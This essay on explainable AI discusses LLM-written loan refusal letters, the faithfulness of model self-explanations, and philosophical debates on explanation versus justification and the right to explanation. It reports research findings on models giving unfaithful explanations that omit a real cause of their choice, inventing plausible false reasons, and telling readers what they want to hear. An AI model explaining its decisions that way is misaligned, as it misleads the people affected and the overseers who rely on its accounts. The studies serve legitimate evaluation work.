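An explanation can also help people notice a weak answer. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of AI-written answers, one of which was better by design. They then added notes, some disclosing that an answer had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the question. People found the better answer more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Although the notes were all truthful, people still did not prefer the better answer in the other 135 comparisons. Some explained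 that they liked the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

A refused loan applicant has nothing comparable to check, so she is closer to Palod and colleagues' participants.

### Turning SHAP values into a letter

SHAP values alone are unlikely to persuade a customer, because few people know what "+0.135" beside "checking account" means. Firms can now have a language model turn the values into a few paragraphs of prose. In November 2026, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens measured how much of the truth remains after this step (*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, 2026).

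Researchers trained models on four public datasets, covering German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese school pupils and US law students. From each dataset, they selected 100 people whom the model had decided against. They calculated SHAP values for each person and gave a language model the three largest, along with the person's details, typical details of accepted people, and instructions for writing the letter. One letter told a loan applicant that the 48-month repayment period was far longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants.

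Another language model then extracted the claims from each letter, and the researchers compared these with the original data in three ways:

- **Value accuracy:** did the letter give the person's details correctly, such as the 48 months?
- **Sign accuracy:** did it correctly state whether each feature counted for or against the person?
- **Rank accuracy:** did it put the features in the right order of importance?

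Each score is the fraction of the letter's claims that were correct. When the researchers checked 100 of the extractions by hand, 94 were completely correct.

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
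| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The two small models, at the bottom of the table, usually got people's details right but often reversed the effect of those details. Each letter covered three features, so a sign accuracy of 71% to 76% means that the letters averaged nearly one reversed reason each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed about one reason in every 24 letters.

In 86% of these errors, the letter presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. The small models did this with more than half of the helpful features. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods, because they sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. In the German loan data, for example, a credit history labelled "critical" counted in the applicant's favour, as did having no checking account. GPT-4o mini never described either of these correctly. In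 the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases and explained that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

Sometimes a language model changed the facts as well. For a third of the Portuguese pupils, all three top features pointed towards passing, so the model had nothing obvious to justify the remedial classes with. Two of the language models invented reasons, telling pupils who had never failed a class that their record showed they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini told employees with outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence.

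These errors can fall more heavily on one group even when group membership doesn't affect the language model's output. More of the Saudi women than the men had one to five years of experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 70% of the men but only 37% of the women. Older employees had more experience than young ones, but relabelling young employees as older hardly changed the model's accuracy for them, which confirms that the work records, not the labels, caused the errors.

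Plausible falsehoods are especially harmful because they hide what is odd about a model. A lender's model that rewards a "critical" credit history may have learned a quirk of old data, and a customer or auditor who read about it might object. If the language model explaining the decision replaces the oddity with something that makes sense, they have no reason to. The stronger language models rarely did this, and Van den Bulck and colleagues expect further improvement. But a bank that doesn't want to send customers' details to another company may prefer a small language model it can run itself.

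### Two places where the truth can get lost

Van den Bulck and colleagues treated the SHAP values as the truth and tested only whether the prose matched them. But the values can also mislead people about the model, so a letter can fail in two separate ways. The refused loan applicant could receive either of these:

- "Your steady income counted in your favour. Compared with an applicant we only just approved, your debt and your short address history each cost you 20 points."
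- "We were unable to approve your loan because your income was not sufficient."

The letter about her debt and address history exactly matches her SHAP values against that baseline, so it would score perfectly on sign accuracy. But like those values, it would misleadingly imply that paying off her debt alone would help. The letter about her income contradicts the SHAP values, in which her income is +30. Any language model that treats low income as the usual reason for a refusal could write it.

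The lender can catch the false claim about income fairly easily by comparing each letter with the SHAP values before sending it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend this kind of verification, along with tighter instructions and a fixed output format. But the comparison would not catch the misleading suggestion about her debt, because the letter agrees with the values.

### When a language model explains its own answer

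If a language model makes the decision itself and then explains it, there are no SHAP values to check the explanation against. Herrewijnen and colleagues call such explanations "questionably faithful". They argue that the model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without access to a record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Models also tend to agree with the people they are talking to, so an explanation may reflect what the reader wants to hear.

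*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that people, too, can justify a decision without knowing what caused it. Psychologists have secretly switched people's choices and heard them give convincing reasons for options they never picked. Giving a good reason for a decision is a different skill from identifying what caused it, and a language model may have only the first.

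Researchers have tested explanations directly by adding a cue to a question to push the model towards a particular answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions the cue. If the cue changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause of the decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) say in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this test is becoming less useful because the cues seldom change newer models' answers.

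Researchers found a clear omission without planting any cue. They asked GPT-5.2 what a car should do if going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Under that principle, the model should have gone straight again, but it chose to swerve into the men. The pedestrians' sex seems to have made the difference, but the model did not mention this in its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

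### Predicting a model from its explanations

One striking case doesn't show how often explanations mislead. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured how much they help someone predict what a model will do next, which is close to the condition that Zerilli sets for a good explanation. Their test works as follows:

1. Give a language model a case, such as a patient's details, and ask for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation.
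2. Find a similar case in the same dataset, differing in at most two features.
3. Show a second model, the predictor, the original case, the answer and the new case. Ask it to predict the first model's answer to the new case.
4. Ask the predictor again, this time showing it the explanation as well.
5. Get the first model's actual answer to the new case and see which predictions were right.

Over many cases, this gives the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations. The researchers then calculate

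gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong without explanations, so the gain is the proportion of those errors that explanations remove, net of any new errors they cause. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Misleading explanations would make the gain negative.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results from five predictors. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. They helped most with diabetes cases, where the average gain was 43%, and least with moral dilemmas, where it was 6%.

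Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer could achieve a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

The researchers also counted an explanation as highly misleading if all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading it. About 7% of explanations from frontier models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were highly misleading, compared with 15% of those from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. In the income cases, changes to a person's education or occupation were more likely to produce a highly misleading explanation, while changes to race or sex made no difference. This did not support the researchers' suspicion that models might hide the influence of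 characteristics such as race and sex. The models mostly seem to have had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts.

The average gain is compatible with the result of the false trust experiment, because an explanation can contain useful information about a model and people can still trust it too much, especially when it comes with a wrong answer. The predictors were also language models with one narrow task, and a customer reading a refusal letter may draw quite different conclusions from the same text.

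Mayne and colleagues then tested whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models lack. They replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. It fell consistently, even when the other model was stronger. This is some evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that models have no access to how they reach their answers, but the advantage is small. For GPT-5 models the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, and across all the model families, another model's explanations kept about nine-tenths of the gain. Models trained on similar text may weigh a patient's age and symptoms in similar ways, in which case one model's explanation could be largely true of both. Even so, a model that had taken no part in the decision,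 and was only giving a sensible reason for it, could provide most of what made these explanations useful.

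## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

Someone who took no part in a decision can still give a good reason for it. A lawyer who had never seen the lender's formula could defend the refusal by pointing out that the applicant has large debts and recently moved house. That defence might be sound, but it would not show how the formula produced its result. Philosophers distinguish between what led to an act and what counts in its favour. Some now argue that people subject to automated decisions need a justification of the decision more than an explanation of what produced it.

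### Reasons that move people and reasons that favour an act

A motivating reason is a consideration that moved someone to act. A normative reason is, in a phrase Babic and colleagues take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, "a consideration that counts in favour of" an act, whether or not it moved anyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that either can occur without the other. He imagined jumping into a canal because of a mistaken belief. That belief was his motivating reason, but nothing counted in favour of jumping. If he also failed to notice that the canal was frozen, he had a reason not to jump that didn't move him.

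When someone acts for a good reason, the same consideration both motivates the person and counts in favour of the act. Jonathan Dancy, whom Babic and colleagues also quote, therefore uses the labels "motivating reason" and "normative reason" to distinguish the question of what moved the person from the question of whether it was a good reason.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a blood donor. John suspects that he has caught a disease that spreads through blood. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood for the first time because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. His doctor could test him just as well, but he can't be bothered to go. This fully explains why John gave blood, and donating was an effective way to get his answer. But the explanation makes his act look worse, because he knowingly put other people at risk to save himself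 a trip.

A model has no beliefs or desires, so the term "motivating reason" fits it only loosely. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) separates causal explanations from those that cite an agent's motives. If Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness is the cause but not a consideration she acted on. In the loan formula, high debt and a short address history are more like Aruna's illness. They caused the refusal, but the formula did not judge them to be good grounds for refusing, although the people who wrote it presumably did.

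The difference is easy to miss because people ask "why?" both when they want a decision explained and when they want it justified. *Explaining Reasons* even analyses a normative reason as an explanation of why acting would be good in some way. On this view, a refusal letter explains why the lender refused, while a defence of the refusal explains why refusing was a good idea.

Philosophers of science make a parallel distinction. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, which is how someone came to think of a theory, from the context of justification, which is the grounds for accepting it. A standard illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream is not evidence for the ring, but chemists could test the structure without knowing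 where the idea came from. A loan refusal is harder to test, because the applicant never gets the money and so nobody can find out whether she would have repaid it.

### Grounds for a prediction and grounds for a decision

Even excellent reasons to believe a prediction may not settle what to do with it. Researchers at Stanford trained a neural network on health records to predict which patients would die within 3 to 12 months. If a hospital had tested such a network thoroughly, its doctors would have epistemic justification for believing a prediction, but they would still have to decide whether to tell the patient. Babic and colleagues treat this as a question about the patient's dignity and autonomy, and point out that explaining how the network made its prediction would not answer it.

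In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) applies the same distinction to the view that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation. Buijsman argues that reliability may justify believing a prediction without settling whether anyone may use the system where mistakes have serious consequences.

The loan formula's pass mark of 60, for example, reflects the lender's choice of how much risk to accept. The lender would have to make that choice even if it knew each applicant's exact chance of default, and no repayment record could show that 60 was the right number.

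### The argument for justifying instead of explaining

The argument that Babic and colleagues make has five premises:

1. To explain a decision, in the sense people expect, is to give the reasons that moved the decision-maker.
2. LIME, SHAP and similar methods promise such reasons but can't supply them, because they build a separate approximation of the model afterwards.
3. The approximation doesn't supply good normative reasons either, because fitting it is a technical process that doesn't reliably track moral considerations.
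4. Whether a decision is acceptable depends on the normative reasons for it, not on what moved the decision-maker.
5. People can work out and state normative reasons for a decision even when the model behind it is opaque.

Some conclude that people subject to automated decisions have a claim to a justification rather than an explanation. People can trust a reliable model if they can justify its decisions, even if nobody can explain the model.

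They defend disregarding motives mainly with examples from the law. A US appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and does not try to discover what drove the trial judge. The appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too friendly to the police, but still assesses whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound. Similarly, a judge may have to decide whether "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act covers wetlands. The quality of the interpretation depends on matters such as whether wetlands generally connect to rivers, and the judge's private wish to protect wetlands makes the interpretation no better or worse.

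Tom needs a kidney transplant, and an algorithm has put him low in the queue. A technical explanation, such as a list of attributions, would not tell him whether he deserves to be there. Babic and colleagues would instead ask how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery and how many good years he would gain compared with other patients. They would also ask whether the procedure respected limits that hold whatever the consequences, such as never considering a patient's race or religion.

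The claim that post-hoc methods can't identify what produced a decision is too strong. One argument for it is that LIME would give different coefficients for two applicants, Steve and Stacey, so its linear model can't describe the black box everywhere. But different applicants can have different true explanations. Under the loan formula, a refused applicant with a steady income and a long address history could get a loan just by reducing her debt, while one with a steady income and low debt could get a loan just by waiting. Better support for the claim comes from evidence that attributions often mislead people about nearby cases, though this varies between models and methods.

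Babic and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the methods provide. In their introduction they allow that the methods may provide normative reasons "at most", but when they discuss Tom they deny even that. The denial is more convincing, because a number beside "address history" doesn't show whether a lender ought to consider it.

### Four possible refusals

The loan case shows that whether an explanation is true doesn't depend on whether the decision is good. Suppose the lender once approved everyone for a year to learn who repays. If a third of the borrowers who scored 50 defaulted, compared with a twentieth of those who scored 60 or more, the lender has good grounds for refusing the applicant, assuming it is fair to consider address histories. If borrowers who scored 50 repaid as reliably as everyone else, but the lender never looked at the results and kept its old formula, it has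 no good grounds for refusing her, even though her score of 50 still explains the refusal.

In either version, the lender could truthfully write to her that her debt and short address history together lost her 40 points and that she would have to change both. Or it could falsely tell her that her income was too low.

| | The lender has good grounds | The lender has no good grounds |
|---|---|---|
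| **True explanation** | She learns what counted against her, and the lender can defend it. | She learns what counted against her, and can ask for evidence that it matters. |
| **False explanation** | The lender was right to refuse her, but she tries to raise an income that was never the problem. | She argues about her income, and the bad rule stays hidden. |

A truthful letter explaining why a lender refused a loan would be the same whether or not the lender had good grounds, so the applicant can't tell from it whether the refusal was right. She also can't tell from good repayment records whether the letter is true. To this extent, the example supports Babic and colleagues.

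A lender that rightly refuses a loan applicant but sends her a letter giving false reasons has still wronged her, because she may waste months acting on it. Justifying the decision doesn't excuse a false account of how it was made. A true account is especially useful to her when the lender has no good grounds for refusing, because she can see which rule to challenge.

### When the cause decides whether an act was justified

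Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that an appeal judge would care about the trial judge's motive if there were evidence of a bribe. They call this an extreme exception, but the reasons for it apply more widely. The appeal court relies on the trial judge's view of which witnesses were credible, and this makes sense only if the trial judge was honestly trying to work that out. A bribe also wrongs the losing side even when the verdict is correct, because both sides were entitled to an impartial judge.

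Their example of a child who throws a rock at a window has a similar gap. They say that a parent who asks for an explanation wants to know why the child thought this was acceptable, not how the child's arm moved. That is true, but the child might answer, "I was trying to hit a wasp." This answer gives a motive without describing the arm's movement or defending the throw, and most parents would want to hear it before deciding how angry to be.

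Intentional discrimination depends on motive too. Suppose two lenders use the same formula. One included address history because it predicted repayment. The other included it to keep out recent immigrants, then found that it also predicted repayment. Both would refuse the same people, and any method of explaining the model would give identical results, but only the second lender set out to exclude people because of where they come from. Because these motives belong to people, an investigator would find the difference in the lenders' emails and meeting notes, even if the model were opaque.

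As Vredenburgh explains, US employment law uses statistical patterns as well as motive to test for discrimination, because motives are hard to detect in a single case. An employer whose hiring shows a troubling pattern must justify its practice, whatever it intended.

The strength of a complaint can depend heavily on how the decision was made, as an extreme version of Babic and colleagues' kidney queue shows. Of the 100 patients, the first 50 are White, between 51 and 60 years old and in poor health. The other 50 are Black, between 21 and 30 and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in place 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this result. Yet treating the sickest patients first, a rule they use elsewhere as a plausible starting point, could produce exactly this split, and so could putting White patients first. Nobody can tell from the queue alone which rule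 the hospital used, and Tom's complaint is much stronger if it used race.

They add that if coin tosses had decided the order, someone might defend the result because the procedure was neutral. But a fair random order would put all 50 White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom should not accept this defence without proof of how the hospital made the list.

They also give the example of a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients turn out to be four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. They say the imbalance would not undermine the rule if the White patients really were sicker, but might well undermine it if the doctors' measure of sickness was worse at detecting illness in Black patients. Whether the policy is justified therefore depends on the cause of the imbalance, so judging it requires a true explanation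 of what went wrong. Doctors could find the cause without looking inside a model, by examining the refused patients more thoroughly and counting the missed cases.

Babic and colleagues concede in another footnote that understanding a procedure can be enough reason to distrust it, as with the organ-allocation procedure that penalises owners of red sports cars. But if examining how a procedure works can reveal grounds for rejecting it, a justification given without that examination is only provisional.

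An auditor could in principle discover the penalty from outcomes alone, but would have to think of comparing patients by car. Suppose that half of all patients normally get an organ, that the penalty lowers this to 45% for owners of red sports cars, and that one patient in a hundred owns one. The auditor would need records of about 78,000 patients, including about 780 owners, for an 80% chance of finding a difference significant at the 5% level. Someone who could read the procedure would find the penalty at once. This is a stronger argument for readable models than for LIME or SHAP, which might reveal the penalty only if someone ran them on an owner's case.

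### Defences written after the event

A justification can also be a rationalisation. At a 2022 panel discussion reported by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Boris Babic criticised post-hoc explanations with the example of a court clerk who tells a prisoner that the judge denied parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The prisoner would object to such an obviously bad reason. The clerk could do more harm by inventing a respectable reason, such as a lack of remorse, which the prisoner might accept.

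Suppose the lender decided each application by tossing a coin, then hired a good writer to defend the result. The writer would cite an applicant's debt and recent move if she was refused, or her steady income if she was approved. Either defence would cite genuine normative reasons, but neither would be evidence that such reasons influenced the lender.

Software could also write these defences. *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, by Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, describes a medical system in which an opaque algorithm makes the decision and a second algorithm produces a medical justification for it afterwards. If the second algorithm produces a justification for any decision it is given, readers can learn little about the decision from its output, much as they could learn little from the language model that produced arguments for both right and wrong answers in the experiment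 on false trust.

Babic, Savulescu and colleagues now think that people should write justifications, at least for the present. They accept that decision-makers can produce false ones, but argue that requiring justifications is still a check on power. A hospital that claims to have treated the poorest patients first has to defend that policy. Having to give reasons also makes people stop and think, and shows some respect to a patient who has been refused care. They reject justifications whose only purpose is to placate people.

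Public scrutiny can reveal that a stated reason is bad, but it is less likely to reveal that a decent reason played no part in the decision. Finding that out requires comparing cases. If the lender says it refused the applicant because of her debt and short address history, it should also have refused other people with the same record. A lender that decided by coin toss would soon fail this test. Babic and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a hospital switches from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest after noticing a racial imbalance. The hospital can defend each rule separately, and the full group of treated patients may end up balanced, but Babic and colleagues think the hospital should at least disclose the switch and the reason for it.

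US courts guard against such rationalisations when they review government agencies. Since *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), they have judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and have refused to uphold it on better grounds its lawyers offer later. This rule makes it harder for a public body to follow an opaque score and look for reasons afterwards.

A decision can be right by luck. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines making a chess move to make the board look more balanced. The move happens to be the best available, so it is justified, but nobody who knew his reason would take his advice on the next one. Similarly, an algorithm might label someone dangerous because of their race, and the person might happen to be dangerous. Justifying one decision gives people little reason to trust the next unless something connects the good reasons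 to the decisions. A faithful explanation could show that connection, and perhaps a long record of tested decisions could too.

### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. By the same reasoning, it makes no sense to require all AI to be explainable. Nobody needs an explanation for a move in the board game Go. When a bank's algorithm flags a card payment as suspicious, the customer can confirm the payment, so what matters is how often the algorithm is right.

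He also includes in this harmless group a system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. He reports that it detected 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that, at worst, it misses a case that the operator would have handled without it anyway. But in a footnote he credits Seumas Miller with the worry that operators might come to assume there is no heart attack unless the system finds one. If so, the system could cause harm, and someone would have to study how operators used it before classing it as harmless.

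When a decision can cause serious harm, Robbins wants to know all the considerations that contributed to it, so that a person can accept, challenge or overrule it. Babic and colleagues present their theory as a way of carrying out his proposal, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They would allow an opaque model to help allocate kidneys if people can justify the results, whereas Robbins holds that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

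He supports this by arguing that an explanation is useful for checking a decision only if someone already knows which considerations are acceptable. He adds that anyone who knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. For example, a lender that knows it should consider debt and income, but not height or race, can write its own rules.

Buijsman (2023), who defends explanation in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people can often judge reasons without being able to write the rules. For example, they can tell whether someone has identified a cat on the right basis, though nobody has managed to write an exact definition of a cat's appearance. Babic and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, make a similar point about law schools. The schools might agree to consider only college grades and an entrance test without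 knowing the best way to combine them, and machine learning could find the weights.

These replies refute the dilemma, but they also show that a list of acceptable considerations does little to establish whether a decision is justified. A reader might accept that the lender considers both debt and address history, but to judge the refusal, they would also need to know how the lender's formula combines the two and whether the repayment records support that formula.

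Robbins and Vredenburgh also disagree about who should receive the explanation. Robbins would give it mainly to the person using the system, such as a doctor or loan officer, because a customer can't tell whether a particular debt-to-income ratio is high enough to justify a refusal. Vredenburgh agrees that customers have this problem, but concludes that they should get expert help.

### Disagreement about good grounds

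Even a sincere justification depends on standards that people dispute. Tom could be near the top of the queue if patients are ranked by the years of life they would gain, but near the bottom if they are ranked by how sick they are. Babic and colleagues note that the US organ network tries to balance considerations like these. They leave open whether a justification should rest on a fair procedure, fair outcomes or both. In their view, drawing lots might be defensible for distributing scarce vaccines in an emergency, but would normally be wrong for organs.

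They are less clear about who should settle such disputes. They say that the decision about Tom is justifiable if it fits society's moral commitments, but later they reject morality by majority vote, arguing that slavery was wrong however many people supported it. They criticise the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's judgments about whom a self-driving car should save, for treating the most common preferences as a guide to what is right. They propose reflective equilibrium instead, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. But two careful people could do this and still disagree about Tom.

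The lender's view of what counts as a good reason is therefore open to challenge, but people can challenge it only if they know what it is.

### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

Vredenburgh starts with teachers in Washington, D.C., where the school system introduced a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to identify poor performers. The city fired teachers partly because of their scores, and nobody could explain to them why. A mathematics teacher, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

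Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. It includes the abilities to represent one's interests to those who make the rules, to plan one's life around the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and in which others have power over them. Following Scanlon's account of rights, she argues that people have this right because it protects an important interest that is under threat, nothing else protects that interest as well, and the burden it imposes is tolerable.

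She thinks people usually need to know the rule and the main reasons for it, which she calls a normative explanation, rather than the motives behind a particular decision. To plan ahead, they also need to know what generally leads to the outcomes the rule rewards, such as which habits make people more likely to repay loans. People can learn a lot from a general rule, as they did with Australia's system for detecting welfare overpayments. The system spread people's yearly income evenly across the year, and so sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases.

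This brings her closer to Babic and colleagues than the titles of their papers suggest, because what they call a justification consists largely of a rule and the reasons for it. Unlike their justification, her explanation has to cite the rules that really apply. She points out that false explanations are useless or harmful to people trying to follow or contest a rule. By this standard, the lender could not defend its refusal with a sound reason that played no part in its formula.

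She uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that evidence of unfairness would be enough. Companies repeatedly turned him down for low-skilled jobs he was qualified to do, and a friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people don't have a father who is a lawyer, and would not have known what the score was supposed to measure or whether it was relevant to the job. They would have needed the employer's reasons for using it.

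In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, including an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. According to a summary by MINT, a research group both are affiliated with, they accept that explanations sometimes serve moral purposes but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

Vredenburgh's case is weakest on feasibility. To keep costs down, she would let an institution use a complex algorithm and explain it with simpler rules that approximate it. She says the techniques for producing these rules are possible and cheap. The rules may be cheap to produce, but making sure they are accurate enough is harder, as the lender's one-line rule about high debt showed.

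Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be too complex for simple rules to describe accurately, and her response depends on what is at stake. Where an institution distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with them. She is more flexible about important benefits, for which rougher explanations may be enough. The right she defends does not apply when little is at stake. She would also provide free experts, because people may not understand even an accurate rule.

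She says US credit law treats credit as an entitlement, because it requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal. The lender in the loan case could meet her standard by publishing its formula and its reasons for thinking that a short address history matters. If the applicant had moved to escape a violent partner, she could then argue that those reasons don't apply to her.

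## Whether a tested record can replace an explanation

A lender that uses a large neural network has no short formula to publish, but it can publish how often the network's predictions came true. Some philosophers think a good enough record justifies believing a prediction that nobody can explain. Their best-known argument comes from medicine, where doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work.

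### Reliability as grounds for belief

The view draws on reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it produces mostly true beliefs. Eyesight and memory are such processes, unlike guesswork and wishful thinking. The believer doesn't need to know how the process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) describes two birdwatchers who both correctly believe they have seen a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert is justified, even though she couldn't describe how her brain matched the bird to her memories. A network that usually names birds correctly is like the expert, and Smart and colleagues think people who rely on such models are already reliabilists, whether they know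 it or not.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected that a reliable process isn't enough to justify a belief. He imagined Norman, who is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, but it doesn't seem justified. A doctor who followed an untested model that happened to be accurate would be in Norman's position. Anyone making decisions about other people therefore needs evidence that the process they use is reliable.

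Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed a version of reliabilism for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied it to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff can believe that a dose is right because the system reliably gives right doses, and they can have four kinds of evidence for this:

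- its results match known solutions and experimental data;
- they don't depend on some arbitrary feature of the model;
- similar methods have a history of working;
- experts have assessed it.

Durán and Jongsma argue that an explanation can't justify trust the way a tested record can, because it comes from a second program that people also have to trust. That is a fair objection to a heatmap nobody has checked, but explanations can be tested too, and tests like the one by Mayne and colleagues provide a record of how reliable they are.

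In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), Durán treats accuracy as only part of reliability. His main example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It was correct about 95% of the time. Durán denies that this accuracy justifies believing that anyone is a criminal, because crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not take into account. He also asks whether a system draws on sound scientific knowledge and whether other researchers have scrutinised it, but doesn't settle how to weigh these criteria when they conflict.

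### The argument from medicine

Explanations and test results sometimes conflict in medicine, where respectable theories have often supported bad treatments. This point is central to the philosopher Alex John London's 2019 argument for putting accuracy before explanation. Surgeons once removed as much breast tissue as possible, believing this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease and died at higher rates than the comparison group. But doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. London concludes that careful testing is often better evidence than a plausible account of why something should work. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If a hospital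 chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed.

Doctors have used paracetamol for more than a century, but researchers still disagree about exactly how it relieves pain, according to *Paracetamol and Caffeine Combination in Pain Management*. People in the UK buy nearly 6,300 tonnes of it a year, *Paracetamol and NSAIDs in Cancer Pain Management* reports. But a drug's long record in one use may not show that it works in another. For cancer pain, the same review cites three short studies, with 122 participants in total, that left it unclear whether adding paracetamol to strong opioids gave any more relief. London would likewise approve a model only for the specific tasks it has been tested on.

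Most people who take paracetamol rely on regulators to have read the trials, and patients would have to rely on institutions in the same way for models. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) describe regulatory approval as assurance that a developer followed proper quality and safety procedures in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper for the European Society for Organ Transplantation. Theunissen and Browning (2022) argue in *Putting explainable AI in context* that doctors need an "institutional explanation", which gives them reasons to rely on a system instead of reasons for each output. But approval is good evidence for a model only if the institution would have rejected a bad one.

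A model's record is also less durable than a drug's. A paracetamol tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can fall when it moves to another hospital in the same city. Developers can also change a model after approval. Kourounis and colleagues note that European rules are written for a fixed model with reviewed updates, and that regulators haven't worked out how to handle one that keeps learning.

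In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. One critic of London's analogy cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that explanations don't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere, because a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. They seem right about this case, since the hospital needed to test the model in its own lighting, and an explanation of the network would have helped little.

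Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge of lethal prejudice differently. Clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, and designers have reason to consider this, since an accurate system that doctors refuse to use won't help patients. Surveys and trials could test whether doctors have this preference, and better evidence of accuracy might change it.

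### What the record has to contain

A single accuracy figure can hide a model's failures. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 10,000 patients, 400 of whom belong to a group that was rare in the training data.

| | Patients | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 400 | 120 | 280 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 9,600 | 9,380 | 220 | 97.7% |
| **All patients** | **10,000** | **9,500** | **500** | **95%** |

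The model is 95% accurate overall but wrong for 70% of the small group. That group makes up 4% of the patients but accounts for 56% of the errors. A model with a 5% overall error rate could be wrong for most people in any one group that makes up less than a tenth of the patients.

The small group can also be the people who are ill. If 5% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate and misses every case. A useful record therefore gives missed cases and false alarms separately for each group, and covers enough people in each. If the hospital had tested the model on only 200 patients, about eight would have belonged to the small group. If the model had been wrong for five of them, its true error rate for the group could plausibly have been anywhere from 24% to 91%.

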